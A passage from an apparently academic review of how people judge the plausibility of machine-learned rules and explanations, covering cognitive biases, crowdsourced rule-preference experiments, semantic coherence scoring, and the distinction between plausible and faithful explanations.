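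Alignment is the better aim of the two, but a designer can improve it by removing a useful rule. Before the software printed the numbers, deleting the February rule would also have reduced the average gap, to 0.20, even though it was the only useful rule in the set. Alignment is therefore safer for comparing ways of presenting the same rules than for choosing which rules to keep. It also does not guarantee comprehension, because users could achieve perfect alignment by copying the printed figures without reading any conditions.

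A more serious problem is that the data are not always the right standard. The rule that classified patients who did not know the date as normal fitted its few cases well, almost certainly by coincidence. A neurologist who disbelieved it was relying on much more evidence than those records, but that disbelief could count as an error in an alignment score based only on the records. To avoid this, the objective side would have to include domain knowledge as well as data, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each.

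Researchers also need to ask users a question that can be answered from the data. Asthma patients with pneumonia were less likely to die under usual care, so doctors who doubted this were wrong, but doctors were right to refuse to send such patients home because of the rule. If a researcher asked only whether the rule was plausible, a "no" could express either judgement. Alignment therefore requires the epistemic reading of plausibility and a precise statement of what the user is supposed to believe.

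### How people judge plausibility

In psychology, Connell and Keane (2006) propose in *A Model of Plausibility* that people judge how plausible a scenario is by forming a mental representation of it, filling the gaps with inferences, and then assessing how well the result fits their prior knowledge. For example, people who read that a bottle fell off a shelf and smashed infer that the fall broke it, because they know that bottles are often fragile, that shelves are high up, and that fragile things break when they hit the ground.

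On this theory, a scenario is plausible if several separate pieces of knowledge support the inference, the explanation is not convoluted, and people have to assume little beyond the description. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" meets all three conditions. If the balloon melted instead, people would have to assume that the pin was extremely hot.

Connell and Keane turned the theory into a program called PAM, which takes two sentences and rates their plausibility from 0 to 10. It searches a store of everyday knowledge for chains of conditions that could connect the events they describe. The rating rises with the number of chains and falls when the chains are longer or depend on something hypothetical. Four chains with an average length of three conditions give 7.1, and three such chains give 6.5. If one of those three chains depends on something hypothetical, the rating falls to 6.1.

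They compared PAM's ratings with people's average ratings for 60 pairs of sentences, including a group that began "The waitress dropped the cup". The correlation was 0.78, and they had not adjusted the stored knowledge to fit people's ratings.

| Second sentence | People's rating | PAM's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| The cup was delicate. | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| The cup glistened. | 4.2 | 3.9 |
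| The cup floated. | 2.0 | 0.0 |

These are single events, whereas a learned rule generalises about many cases, so the results may not carry over exactly. But the theory explains the quality-of-living rules well. People can easily connect the Olympics with a pleasant city, since a host needs money, transport and public facilities. Connecting 18 bands and two new airlines with a pleasant city takes more steps and more guesswork. Justifiability, as Fürnkranz and colleagues define it, depends only on how many of the user's beliefs a model violates, but plausibility also seems to depend on how much of the user's knowledge supports the model.

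The theory also suggests that people can accept a rule they have misread because they judge their own representation of it, which may be wrong. Comprehension comes before acceptance only in the weak sense that people need some representation of a rule before they can judge it.

Across the 60 pairs, people rated scenarios highest when the first event caused the second, averaging 7.8. Scenarios in which one event merely followed the other averaged 4.2. A learned rule describes only what occurs together in the data. Readers may therefore believe more than the data support if they can think of a cause for the rule, or reject a reliable pattern if they can't.

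*Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) reports two experiments in which encouraging people to connect the events of a normally implausible scenario made it seem more plausible. A sentence of explanation beside a learned rule might also make the rule seem more plausible. This could bring perceived plausibility closer to objective plausibility if the explanation is sound and the data support the rule, but a persuasive explanation of a useless rule would widen the gap.

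In Connell and Keane's theory, adding a condition to a rule should lower its plausibility by making the explanation more complicated, but the condition may also bring in more supporting knowledge. The theory allows even a very complex scenario to become plausible with enough support.

### Conditions that belong together

In 1989 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed a theory of explanatory coherence, which concerns how well a hypothesis fits with other claims. According to the theory, a hypothesis coheres with a claim if one explains the other, if together they explain something else, or if they offer analogous explanations. Contradictory claims are incoherent with each other. A hypothesis deserves acceptance if it coheres better overall than its competitors. On this view, people could reasonably find the same rule plausible beside a poor alternative and implausible beside a good one, which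 is a reason for caution about plausibility ratings based on pairs of rules.

*Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, a later paper by Thagard, compares the theory with methods that represent beliefs as probabilities and argues that these methods do not make it obsolete. If people judge rules by explanatory coherence, their judgements could differ from a rule's confidence even when they reason correctly. That would make alignment harder to achieve than if people misjudged probabilities.

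Fürnkranz and colleagues apply the idea of coherence to the conditions within a rule. One of their example rules predicts a high quality of living for a European capital of culture with many book publishers. They expect users to accept this rule because both conditions are about culture, and to find it less plausible if the second condition were about airlines founded in the city. They base this on an earlier study in which many people who rated rules seemed to trust those with related conditions more. But the second condition's topic also differs between the two versions, so people may prefer the first simply because they think publishers have more to do with quality of life than airlines do.

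An ordinary rule learner tends to combine conditions that are unrelated to each other. A city with many publishers probably has many libraries too, so a condition about libraries adds little information to a rule that already has one about publishers. A condition about airlines may separate the remaining cities better.

Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014), in *Learning Semantically Coherent Rules*, changed a rule learner to favour related conditions. As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, the program looks up attribute names in WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, and measures how far apart they are. It combines this distance with the usual measures of how well a condition predicts the class. The resulting rules were more coherent without a significant loss of accuracy.

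Such a gain is possible when the data contain many interchangeable attributes. One of Fürnkranz and colleagues' examples concerns unemployment in French departments, the country's administrative districts. Latitude with longitude, population with area, and mixtures of the two pairs all separate the mainland departments from the overseas ones. The program can therefore choose a related pair without losing accuracy, much as FOCL could drop the condition about the date.

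A more recent method combines the two aims in an explicit formula. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2025), in *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models*, score a rule as

$$H(r) = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{DIS}(r) + \alpha\,\mathrm{COH}(r),$$

where $\mathrm{DIS}$ measures how well the rule separates the classes, $\mathrm{COH}$ is the average similarity between its attributes, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of coherence. They calculate the similarity of two concepts from their places in a hierarchy of meanings:

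$$\mathrm{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,d(c_{\text{shared}})}{d(c_1)+d(c_2)}.$$

Here $d$ is a concept's depth in the hierarchy and $c_{\text{shared}}$ is the two concepts' closest shared ancestor. If the concepts are at depths 4 and 5 and their closest shared ancestor is at depth 3, the similarity is 6/9, or 0.67. If that ancestor is at depth 1 instead, the similarity is 2/9, or 0.22.

Suppose a rule with the less similar pair has a $\mathrm{DIS}$ of 0.85 and one with the more similar pair has 0.80. With $\alpha = 0$, the program ranks the first rule higher. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the scores are 0.72 and 0.77, so it ranks the second higher. A fairly small weight on coherence can therefore change the ranking of rules that predict almost equally well.

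Mahya and Fürnkranz used the method to build small rule sets from random forests, which combine the predictions of several decision trees. They recommend $\alpha = 0.8$, which gives coherence four times the weight of prediction. Each cell of the table lists the forest's figure, then the new rule set's.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Coherence | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 82.7% → 80.3% | 0.137 → 0.383 | 34,553 → 30 |
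| Heart disease | 83.3% → 80.0% | 0.069 → 0.145 | 70 → 14 |
| Titanic (survival) | 75.9% → 71.9% | 0.129 → 0.221 | 272 → 34 |

The paper concludes that accuracy stayed nearly the same, which understates the drop of four percentage points on the Titanic data. For a fourth dataset, on hepatitis, it gives two sets of figures, with losses of 0.9 and 2.9 points.

Similarity of meaning is also only a rough substitute for the coherence Thagard described. Rain and umbrella sales differ in meaning, but rain explains the sales. Two conditions can also be similar because they nearly repeat each other. For example, one rule that Mahya and Fürnkranz present as coherent predicts an income above $50,000 for a person who has a large capital gain, is married, and is a husband. The marriage condition adds almost nothing, because a husband is already married.

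Mahya and Fürnkranz infer from the coherence scores that people will understand the new rule sets better, but they did not test this with users. Having users compare the new sets with the original forests would not show whether coherence itself makes rules more plausible, because the new sets are also much smaller. Researchers would have to show people rules of the same length and accuracy that differ only in how closely their conditions are related.

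## What makes a rule seem plausible: experiments and biases

Connell and Keane's theory leaves open whether longer rules should seem more plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested this with learned rules. In five experiments on CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small tasks, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Participants preferred longer rules in two of four subject areas and had no clear preference in the other two. Part of the preference seems to come from how people read rules, which would make plausibility a less reliable measure of the rules themselves.

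### How the experiments worked

In the main task, participants saw two rules with the same prediction and rated which was more plausible on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers paid seven US cents per judgment and excluded anyone who spent less than three minutes on a page. Participants also had to pass a quiz, in which some questions showed two rules that differed only in the order of their conditions, so the right answer was "no preference".

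The rules concerned traffic accidents in different countries, quality of living in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. The researchers chose these subjects because lay people could understand the rules but could not reliably tell whether they were true. Most people know what an Olympic host city is, for example, but few know how such cities score on an index of quality of living. Participants therefore had to rely on common sense.

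The two rules in a pair usually had similar confidence and support, so the data gave little reason to prefer either. If people still consistently favoured one kind of rule, the cause had to be something else, such as the rule's length or the content of its conditions.

### A short rule and a long rule for poisonous mushrooms

Such pairs exist because rule learners can search in different ways. A conventional program chooses conditions that quickly exclude cases of the wrong class, which tends to produce short rules. Stecher and colleagues gave more weight to keeping cases of the right class, and their program produced longer ones. On the Mushroom dataset, the two methods began with these rules for the class "poisonous":

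| Conditions | Poisonous mushrooms matched | Edible mushrooms matched |
|---|---|---|
| Foul smell | 2,160 | 0 |
| White veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, silky stalk above the ring | 2,192 | 0 |

The two rules match almost the same number of mushrooms, though not necessarily the same ones, and neither makes a mistake. To cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms, the conventional program needed 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, while the other program needed 7 rules with 35 conditions. Which model is smaller therefore depends on whether one counts rules or conditions.

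Fürnkranz and colleagues think the longer rules look more convincing, because many of the short ones rely on a single feature. They relate this to a distinction that Michalski drew in 1983. A discriminative rule separates one class from the others as quickly as possible:

IF trunk THEN elephant.

A characteristic rule describes what members of the class have in common:

IF elephant THEN heavy, large, grey, big ears, tusks, trunk.

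The discriminative rule is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo, but someone who had never seen an elephant would learn little from it. Like a discriminative rule, the five-condition mushroom rule predicts the class from the features, but its fuller description makes it resemble a characteristic rule.

The direction of a rule matters because the probabilities in the two directions can differ greatly. All the foul-smelling mushrooms in the dataset are poisonous, but only 2,160 of the 3,916 poisonous ones smell foul:

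$$P(\text{poisonous} \mid \text{foul}) = 100\%, \qquad P(\text{foul} \mid \text{poisonous}) = \frac{2160}{3916} \approx 55\%.$$

Someone who confused these probabilities might think that a mushroom without a foul smell was safe. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half of the participants mostly gave the inverse of the probability they were supposed to estimate. They suggest that people who read IF–THEN as working in both directions may prefer characteristic rules, because a fuller description seems to define the class better.

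### Did people prefer longer rules?

The first experiment examined how people's preference between two rules related to the difference in the rules' length. Its main statistic, Kendall's tau, compares pairs of judgments. It is the share of pairs in which length difference and preference change in the same direction, minus the share in which they change in opposite directions. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value here means that people tended to prefer longer rules.

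| Subject | Pairs of rules | Judgments | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.20 means that length and preference agree in 60% of comparisons and disagree in 40%. That is a weak tendency, and the mushroom result is only moderate. But the experiment is evidence against the common assumption that people find shorter rules more convincing, since no subject produced a significant preference for them.

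The mushroom result is also less secure than it looks, because all 250 judgments concern the same ten pairs of rules and the analysis treats each judgment as a separate data point. Two or three unusual pairs could therefore account for much of the correlation. In one pair, for example, the first rule classifies a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, and the second does so if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and a brown spore print. Someone who chose the longer rule might have liked its length, or might have doubted that an anise smell makes a mushroom safe.

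### Linda the bank teller

Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that the preference for longer rules was related to the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Their best-known example concerns Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. Participants had to say whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

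Let $L$ be the description of Linda, $B$ "bank teller" and $F$ "feminist". Then

$$P(B \text{ and } F \mid L) = P(B \mid L) \times P(F \mid B, L) \le P(B \mid L),$$

because multiplying by a probability can never make a number larger. If 10 of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 10 are feminist bank tellers, however well feminism fits the description.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the conjunction effect by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their picture of the case. A feminist bank teller resembles Linda more than a bank teller does. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* reports that in Tversky and Kahneman's data, average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98.

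A reader can prefer a longer rule without making an error like the one in the Linda problem. By the conjunction rule, adding a condition can never increase the number of cases a rule matches, so support cannot rise, but confidence can rise or fall. For example, adding "has tusks" to "is a large grey animal" makes "elephant" a much safer prediction. The preference is a comparable error only if the reader thinks the extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases, or trusts the rule more because the extra detail fits a mental picture.

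Psychologists also disagree about whether the Linda answers show an error at all. In *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) describe one camp that emphasises people's general weakness at statistical reasoning and another that emphasises how researchers present the problem. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues belong to the second camp. They point out that "and" has several meanings in ordinary English. "He invited friends and colleagues" normally means that he invited both groups, including friends who were not colleagues. According to Kliegr and colleagues, about half of the participants in Hertwig's experiments found the "and" in the Linda problem ambiguous. When participants shaded diagrams to show how they understood it, about a quarter included everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist.

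On that reading, the second description is at least as probable as the first. But that reading cannot easily explain a figure of 85%. Even if a quarter of participants read "and" that way and all of them chose the feminist bank teller, 80% of the rest would also have had to choose her. *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty* adds that the effect also occurs when the problem mentions neither "and" nor "probability". *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* notes that when participants rated each statement from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them, 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

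Other changes have reduced the error more. Bruckmaier and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of people made the error when they ranked the statements and 42% when they estimated probabilities instead. In another experiment, described by Kliegr and colleagues, offering money for correct answers lowered the error rate from 58% to 33%. The wording and format of the question therefore explain part of the effect, but a substantial part remains.

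The distinction matters for rules because a designer can correct a misreading of "and" by rewriting the rule, but people may still judge by resemblance however the rule is worded.

### The same rules after a test on "and"

The second experiment used the same pairs of rules but added quiz questions on the meaning of "and". In these questions, one rule contained conditions that could not both be true, so it could never apply. Participants had to notice this and prefer the other rule.

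For quality of living, tau fell from 0.20 to −0.03, so the preference for longer rules disappeared. For mushrooms, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28 and remained significant. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that people preferred longer rules partly because they misread "and", thinking that each extra condition made a rule apply to more cases, and that another factor must contribute to the preference for mushrooms.

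However, the new questions may have changed the sample as well as corrected a misreading. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful in general or better at logic, and might have judged the rules differently even without being tested on "and".

### Confidence, support and the two hospitals

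The first two experiments did not show people how well each rule fitted the data. The third did, using the pairs of film rules, which differed most in confidence and support. In one pair, both rules predicted a bad rating:

| Conditions | Films matched | Predicted correctly | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 995 | 518 | 52% |
| In English AND released in 2010 | 55 | 29 | 53% |

The researchers expected people to care about confidence and ignore support, because of a bias that Tversky and Kahneman called insensitivity to sample size. In the standard example, a town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Tversky and Kahneman asked which hospital has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born are boys. Only 22% of participants correctly chose the smaller hospital.

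A sample proportion varies around its true value $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample. If boys and girls are equally likely, this is 7.5 percentage points for 45 births and 12.9 for 15. The larger hospital therefore exceeds 60% on about 7% of days, or 25 days a year, and the smaller one on about 15%, or 55 days. The problem may exaggerate how badly people do, since Bruckmaier and colleagues report that the share of correct answers in later studies, which varied the task and the participants, ranged from 0% to 85%.

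In the film experiment, the correlation between confidence and preference was 0.00 when people did not see the figures and 0.24 when they did. For support, the correlation was −0.07 without the figures and −0.08 with them, neither of which was significant. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that showing confidence makes a rule more plausible, while people largely ignore support.

The result for confidence is fairly convincing, because the same pairs produced no correlation when the figures were hidden. It is less clear that ignoring support was a mistake. Approximate 95% confidence intervals for the two film rules run from 49% to 55% and from 40% to 66%, so the data do not show that either is better. Even the Laplace estimate, which corrects for small samples, is very slightly higher for the rule with 55 films, at 0.526 against 0.521. Support should strongly affect a reader's choice only when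 one of the rules is based on very few cases. Measuring the bias properly would have required a standard for how much support should matter in each pair.

### Relevant conditions and famous ones

In the fourth experiment, participants judged single features and conditions instead of rules. Some rated on a ten-point scale how relevant a feature such as cap shape was to whether a mushroom is poisonous. Others said whether a condition such as winning an Academy Award made a good rating more or less likely. The researchers then checked whether people in the first experiment had preferred the rules with more relevant conditions.

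People generally found rules more plausible when the conditions were more relevant. For quality of living, the correlation (tau) between plausibility and relevance was 0.29 using the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 using its most relevant condition. For mushrooms, it was 0.27 using the most relevant feature but −0.11 using the average. There was no effect for traffic accidents, though only six people rated the relevance of those features.

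The mushroom figures suggest that a single convincing condition can make a whole rule seem plausible. If a rule has one condition that people rate 9 out of 10, adding two conditions rated 3 lowers the average to 5 but leaves the maximum at 9. An extra condition can raise the maximum but never lower it, so longer rules have more chances to include something a reader finds convincing. People might then prefer long rules without misreading "and" or making an error in probability. The experiments do not separate this explanation from the others.

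People seem to rely on their sense of what is relevant when they judge explanations too. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants thought aloud as they used an AI's predictions. One combined a person's education, age and profession into a "career stage", then used it to argue that the AI had given age too little weight in predicting income.

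The fifth experiment tested whether people prefer rules that mention famous things, as the recognition heuristic would suggest. Someone who uses this heuristic and recognises only one of two objects assumes that it scores higher on whatever is being compared. For example, many people in the West think Hong Kong is larger than Chongqing because they have heard only of Hong Kong, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants.

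The heuristic is often sensible. Take all the pairs of cities in which a person recognises exactly one, and let $R$ be the number in which the recognised city is larger and $W$ the number in which it is smaller. Choosing the recognised city beats guessing whenever

$$\frac{R}{R+W} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

This usually holds for cities, because newspapers mention large ones more often. In one experiment, the median participant followed the heuristic in 93% of choices. But there is no obvious reason why a rule about a famous group of cities should predict better than one about an obscure group.

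To measure fame, the researchers calculated the PageRank of the Wikipedia article on each condition. PageRank scores a page by how many other pages link to it and how important those pages are. None of the correlations with plausibility was significant. For a rule's most famous condition, tau was 0.07 for quality of living, 0.05 for traffic accidents and −0.07 for films. Either fame has little effect on plausibility or links on Wikipedia are a poor guide to what the participants recognised, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

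### Measuring the reader as well as the rule

The first two experiments used identical rules, but in one subject area the preference for longer rules disappeared once participants had passed a test on the meaning of "and". This is a serious objection to using plausibility as a measure of interpretability. If ratings rise because a reader misunderstands a word, or because extra detail makes a rule sound better, they depend on the reader as well as the rule.

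Comprehensibility also depends on the reader, but unfamiliar conditions do make a rule harder to use. Misreading "and" as "or" may make a rule seem more plausible, but it doesn't make the rule more accurate or useful.

Newer studies suggest that similar problems affect people's judgments of AI systems, though they test explanations and answers instead of learned rules. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that answers from three language models were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident, but not better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that someone rated a correct answer above an incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference too small to matter.

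In *Trust Me on This* (2026), specific examples often made an AI's response seem more trustworthy, whether or not the examples were factual. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that people trusted a system more when it explained its suggestions, whether as rules, pictures or ordinary language. Some of that trust may have been justified, but a trust questionnaire cannot show whether it was.

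However, not all the biases favour longer rules. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) cites work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred explanations with one cause to those with several, even when the simpler explanation was less probable. Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases that might affect how people read rules, and some of these conflict. The information bias, a tendency to want more information even when it is irrelevant, should make longer rules more attractive. The weak evidence effect should make them less attractive, because weak evidence for a conclusion can lower people's belief in it. In one study, participants who saw weak evidence of a suspect's guilt became less inclined to believe the suspect was guilty.

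With so many biases to choose from, almost any preference can be explained after the fact. To predict how people will respond to a particular rule, we would need to know how strong each bias is. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists discovered most of these biases in tasks unlike reading learned rules.

Researchers could ask an AI to rate the rules to avoid human bias, but the AI might make different errors. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on two versions of a problem like Linda's. Jev was right in all 500 runs of the original version and wrong in all 500 runs of an edited one. Perhaps it had learned the answer to the famous version without learning the principle behind it.

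The CrowdFlower experiments also don't show how specialists would judge rules in their own field. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert participants and no help from a psychologist experienced in designing such studies, and they call for replications in other domains. A cardiologist judging a rule about heart disease can use knowledge that the CrowdFlower participants lacked, so biases may affect the judgment less. There is a little evidence that experts can also like extra detail. When Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač added "supporting factors" (further features that were much more common in one class than in the other) to short medical rules, medical experts found the rules more plausible.

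More recent work has not filled this gap. *Explainable agency* (2024), which compares preferences for simple and complex explanations, included only five experts in its second study. It also did not test whether the explanations helped people make decisions.

### Correcting the presentation

Kliegr and colleagues accept that biases distort judgments of plausibility, but they would keep the measure and bring those judgments closer to the data by changing how software presents the rules. They suggest a correction for almost every bias in their review, including these:

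| Problem | Suggested correction |
|---|---|
| Readers misunderstand "and" | Use clearer wording, or a diagram |
| Readers ignore support | Show counts, and a confidence interval around the confidence figure |
| Readers treat all conditions as equally important | Show how well each condition predicts the class |
| Repetition makes a claim more believable | Remove or group overlapping rules |

One way to make "and" clearer is to use it to join complete statements. "IBM stock will rise tomorrow and Disney stock will fall tomorrow" is hard to misread as meaning that only one of these will happen. There is also evidence from the Linda problem that the phrase "bank tellers who are feminists" may cause fewer errors than "bank tellers and feminists". Bruckmaier and colleagues report that a diagram of overlapping circles reduced the error substantially, and that people see the answer more easily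 if they imagine 200 women who fit Linda's description.

The largest body of evidence concerns replacing percentages with counts. Suppose 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it wrongly gives a positive result to about 10% of healthy women. Most people, including doctors, greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. With counts, the problem becomes much easier. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, while 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. The chance is therefore

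$$\frac{80}{80+950} \approx 7.8\%.$$

*The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports the results of an influential 1995 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, in which people solved 48% of Bayesian reasoning problems with counts and 22% with probabilities. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers*, managers reasoned correctly in 38.8% of answers with counts and 19.7% with percentages. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites an analysis of many studies in which the figures were 24% and 4%. Counts help, but about three quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many of those people convert the counts back into probabilities and then get lost in the calculation.

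This evidence may not fully apply to rules. The screening problem requires people to work out a probability from other figures, whereas rule-learning software has already calculated a rule's confidence. Counts are instead meant to help readers of rules notice how many cases lie behind the percentage. The film experiment showed participants both counts and percentages, yet support had no detectable effect on their preferences. A confidence interval might work better because it directly shows how uncertain a percentage from a small sample is, but this needs testing with learned rules.

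Steyvers and colleagues provide more direct evidence that presentation can bring people's beliefs closer to the facts. They measured the gap with the expected calibration error, which resembles the gap between perceived and objective plausibility. They sorted estimates into groups of similar size, such as all those between 80% and 90%. For each group $B_m$, let $\text{conf}(B_m)$ be the average estimate and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of answers that were correct. Then

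$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of estimates in the group and $N$ is the total. If people give 60 answers an average of 90% and 70% of those are right, and give another 40 answers an average of 60% and 55% of those are right, the error is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$.

The language models' internal probabilities were a fairly good guide to whether their answers were correct, but their ordinary explanations did not convey these probabilities to readers. The researchers produced explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When this wording matched the model's internal probability, the calibration error fell and people got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated the matching by selecting suitable judgments from a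 completed experiment, so a system that chose its wording in real time might do less well. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

Another correction is to show evidence on both sides. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling participants to consider the evidence for and against a claim reduced the share who reasoned one-sidedly from 50% to 27.5%. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that showing lay users the merits and faults of an AI's answer made them less likely to trust it when it was wrong. Software that presents a learned rule could also show some of the cases the rule gets wrong, or another rule that predicts the opposite for some of the same cases.

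None of these corrections can supply knowledge that a reader lacks. In the fourth experiment, people preferred rules whose conditions seemed relevant, but their sense of what is relevant to identifying poisonous mushrooms may have been wrong. Printing how well each condition predicts the class would help if the data were reliable. But if a condition predicts well only by coincidence, or only because of how hospitals treat certain patients, that figure could make a misleading rule more convincing, and only a reader who knows the subject could notice.

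## Plausible explanations and faithful explanations

A person who reads a learned rule and finds it plausible is judging the model itself. A neural network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative cannot be read this way, so its developers use a second program to explain each prediction, for example by highlighting the words it rates as most important. If a person finds the highlighted words convincing, that judgment applies only to the second program's output, because the network may have relied on quite different words.

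### Convincing and accurate

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw on Herman (2017) to define two qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose developers collect people's explanations of their own judgments of film reviews, and train a program to write similar explanations of a network's predictions. For a negative review, it might write "the reviewer found the plot dull". That would probably sound right, because the program has learned what people say about such reviews. But nothing in its training connects the sentence to how the network made its prediction.

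*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an example of the opposite case, using a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. For each possible digit, the model multiplies every pixel's value by a weight and adds up the products, then predicts the digit with the highest total. A map of those products is faithful because each total is simply their sum. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that the top left pixel contributed most to every total. The map for a handwritten 7 is still faithful, but its strongest point is in an empty corner, which few people would find convincing.

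Jacovi and Goldberg warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible one here. Asking the judge whether the explanation is faithful wouldn't help, because people who understood the model well enough to answer wouldn't need the explanation. On this view, human judgments of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility.

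Definitions of plausibility vary a little. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) defines it as agreement with the user's understanding of how the model works. Most researchers instead mean agreement with what people know about the task, which is also what the usual scores measure. A radiologist who has heard that a model reads the labels on X-ray images would find a highlighted label plausible under the first definition but not the second.

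### How researchers score plausibility

Some researchers measure plausibility by asking people to judge explanations. In *SelfExplain* (2021), 14 judges compared explanations for 50 short texts that expressed positive or negative opinions. Without knowing which method had produced each explanation, they rated how adequate and understandable it was and how much they trusted it. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), a clinician read short excerpts from hospital discharge summaries beside a diagnosis code and marked each excerpt as "informative" or not. The same paper notes that an explanation can be plausible to a specialist but not to a lay person. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes evaluations for often ignoring this difference, and recommends taking people's expertise into account when collecting and assessing their ratings.

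Collecting ratings takes a lot of work because every new explanation needs new ones. It takes less work to have people mark, once, the part of each input that they regard as the reason for the right answer. Researchers call this part a human rationale, and a program can compare any number of explanations with it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with human rationales in *ERASER*, covering tasks such as classifying film reviews, checking claims against Wikipedia, and finding what a clinical trial reported.

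Suppose people mark four words in a review, the explanation marks five, and three words are in both sets. With $H$ for the human rationale and $E$ for the explanation,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|E|} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H|} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75,$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67, \qquad \text{intersection over union} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.5.$$

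Precision falls when the explanation includes words that people did not mark, and recall falls when it misses words that they did. $F_1$ combines the two. ERASER also counts two passages as a match if their intersection over union is greater than 0.5. If the explanation's words and the marked words in this example each form a single passage, the explanation narrowly fails, with a value of exactly 0.5. Dropping one of its two extra words would raise the value to 0.6, which is enough for a match.

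Annotators often disagree, and the score then depends on whose marks the researcher uses. If a second annotator also marks four words, but only two of them are in the explanation, then measured against those marks the explanation's precision is 0.4, its recall 0.5 and its $F_1$ 0.44, although neither the explanation nor the network has changed.

DeYoung and colleagues measured how well individual annotators agreed with a reference rationale, usually the majority's. The average $F_1$ was 0.87 for 24 documents used to check claims, but 0.62 for 199 passages used to answer yes-or-no questions. An explanation that scores 0.62 on the yes-or-no questions therefore agrees with the majority about as well as a typical annotator does, but the same score on claim checking would be poor. Even the 0.62 average probably overstates agreement, since each annotator's own marks helped determine the majority.

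Many rationales are also incomplete. If a review calls a film "dull" and later "a waste of money", an annotator may mark only "dull" because one reason is enough. An explanation that highlights "a waste of money" then scores zero. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues collected complete markings for part of their data.

*From Plausible to Actionable* recommends allowing several valid rationales when a task is ambiguous or subjective. The researcher then has to decide how to combine them. In the example with two annotators, the best match gives an $F_1$ of 0.67 and the average gives 0.56. Taking the best match accepts any explanation that at least one person would have given, whereas averaging favours the most conventional one, but neither calculation uses the network.

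### The case against rewarding plausibility

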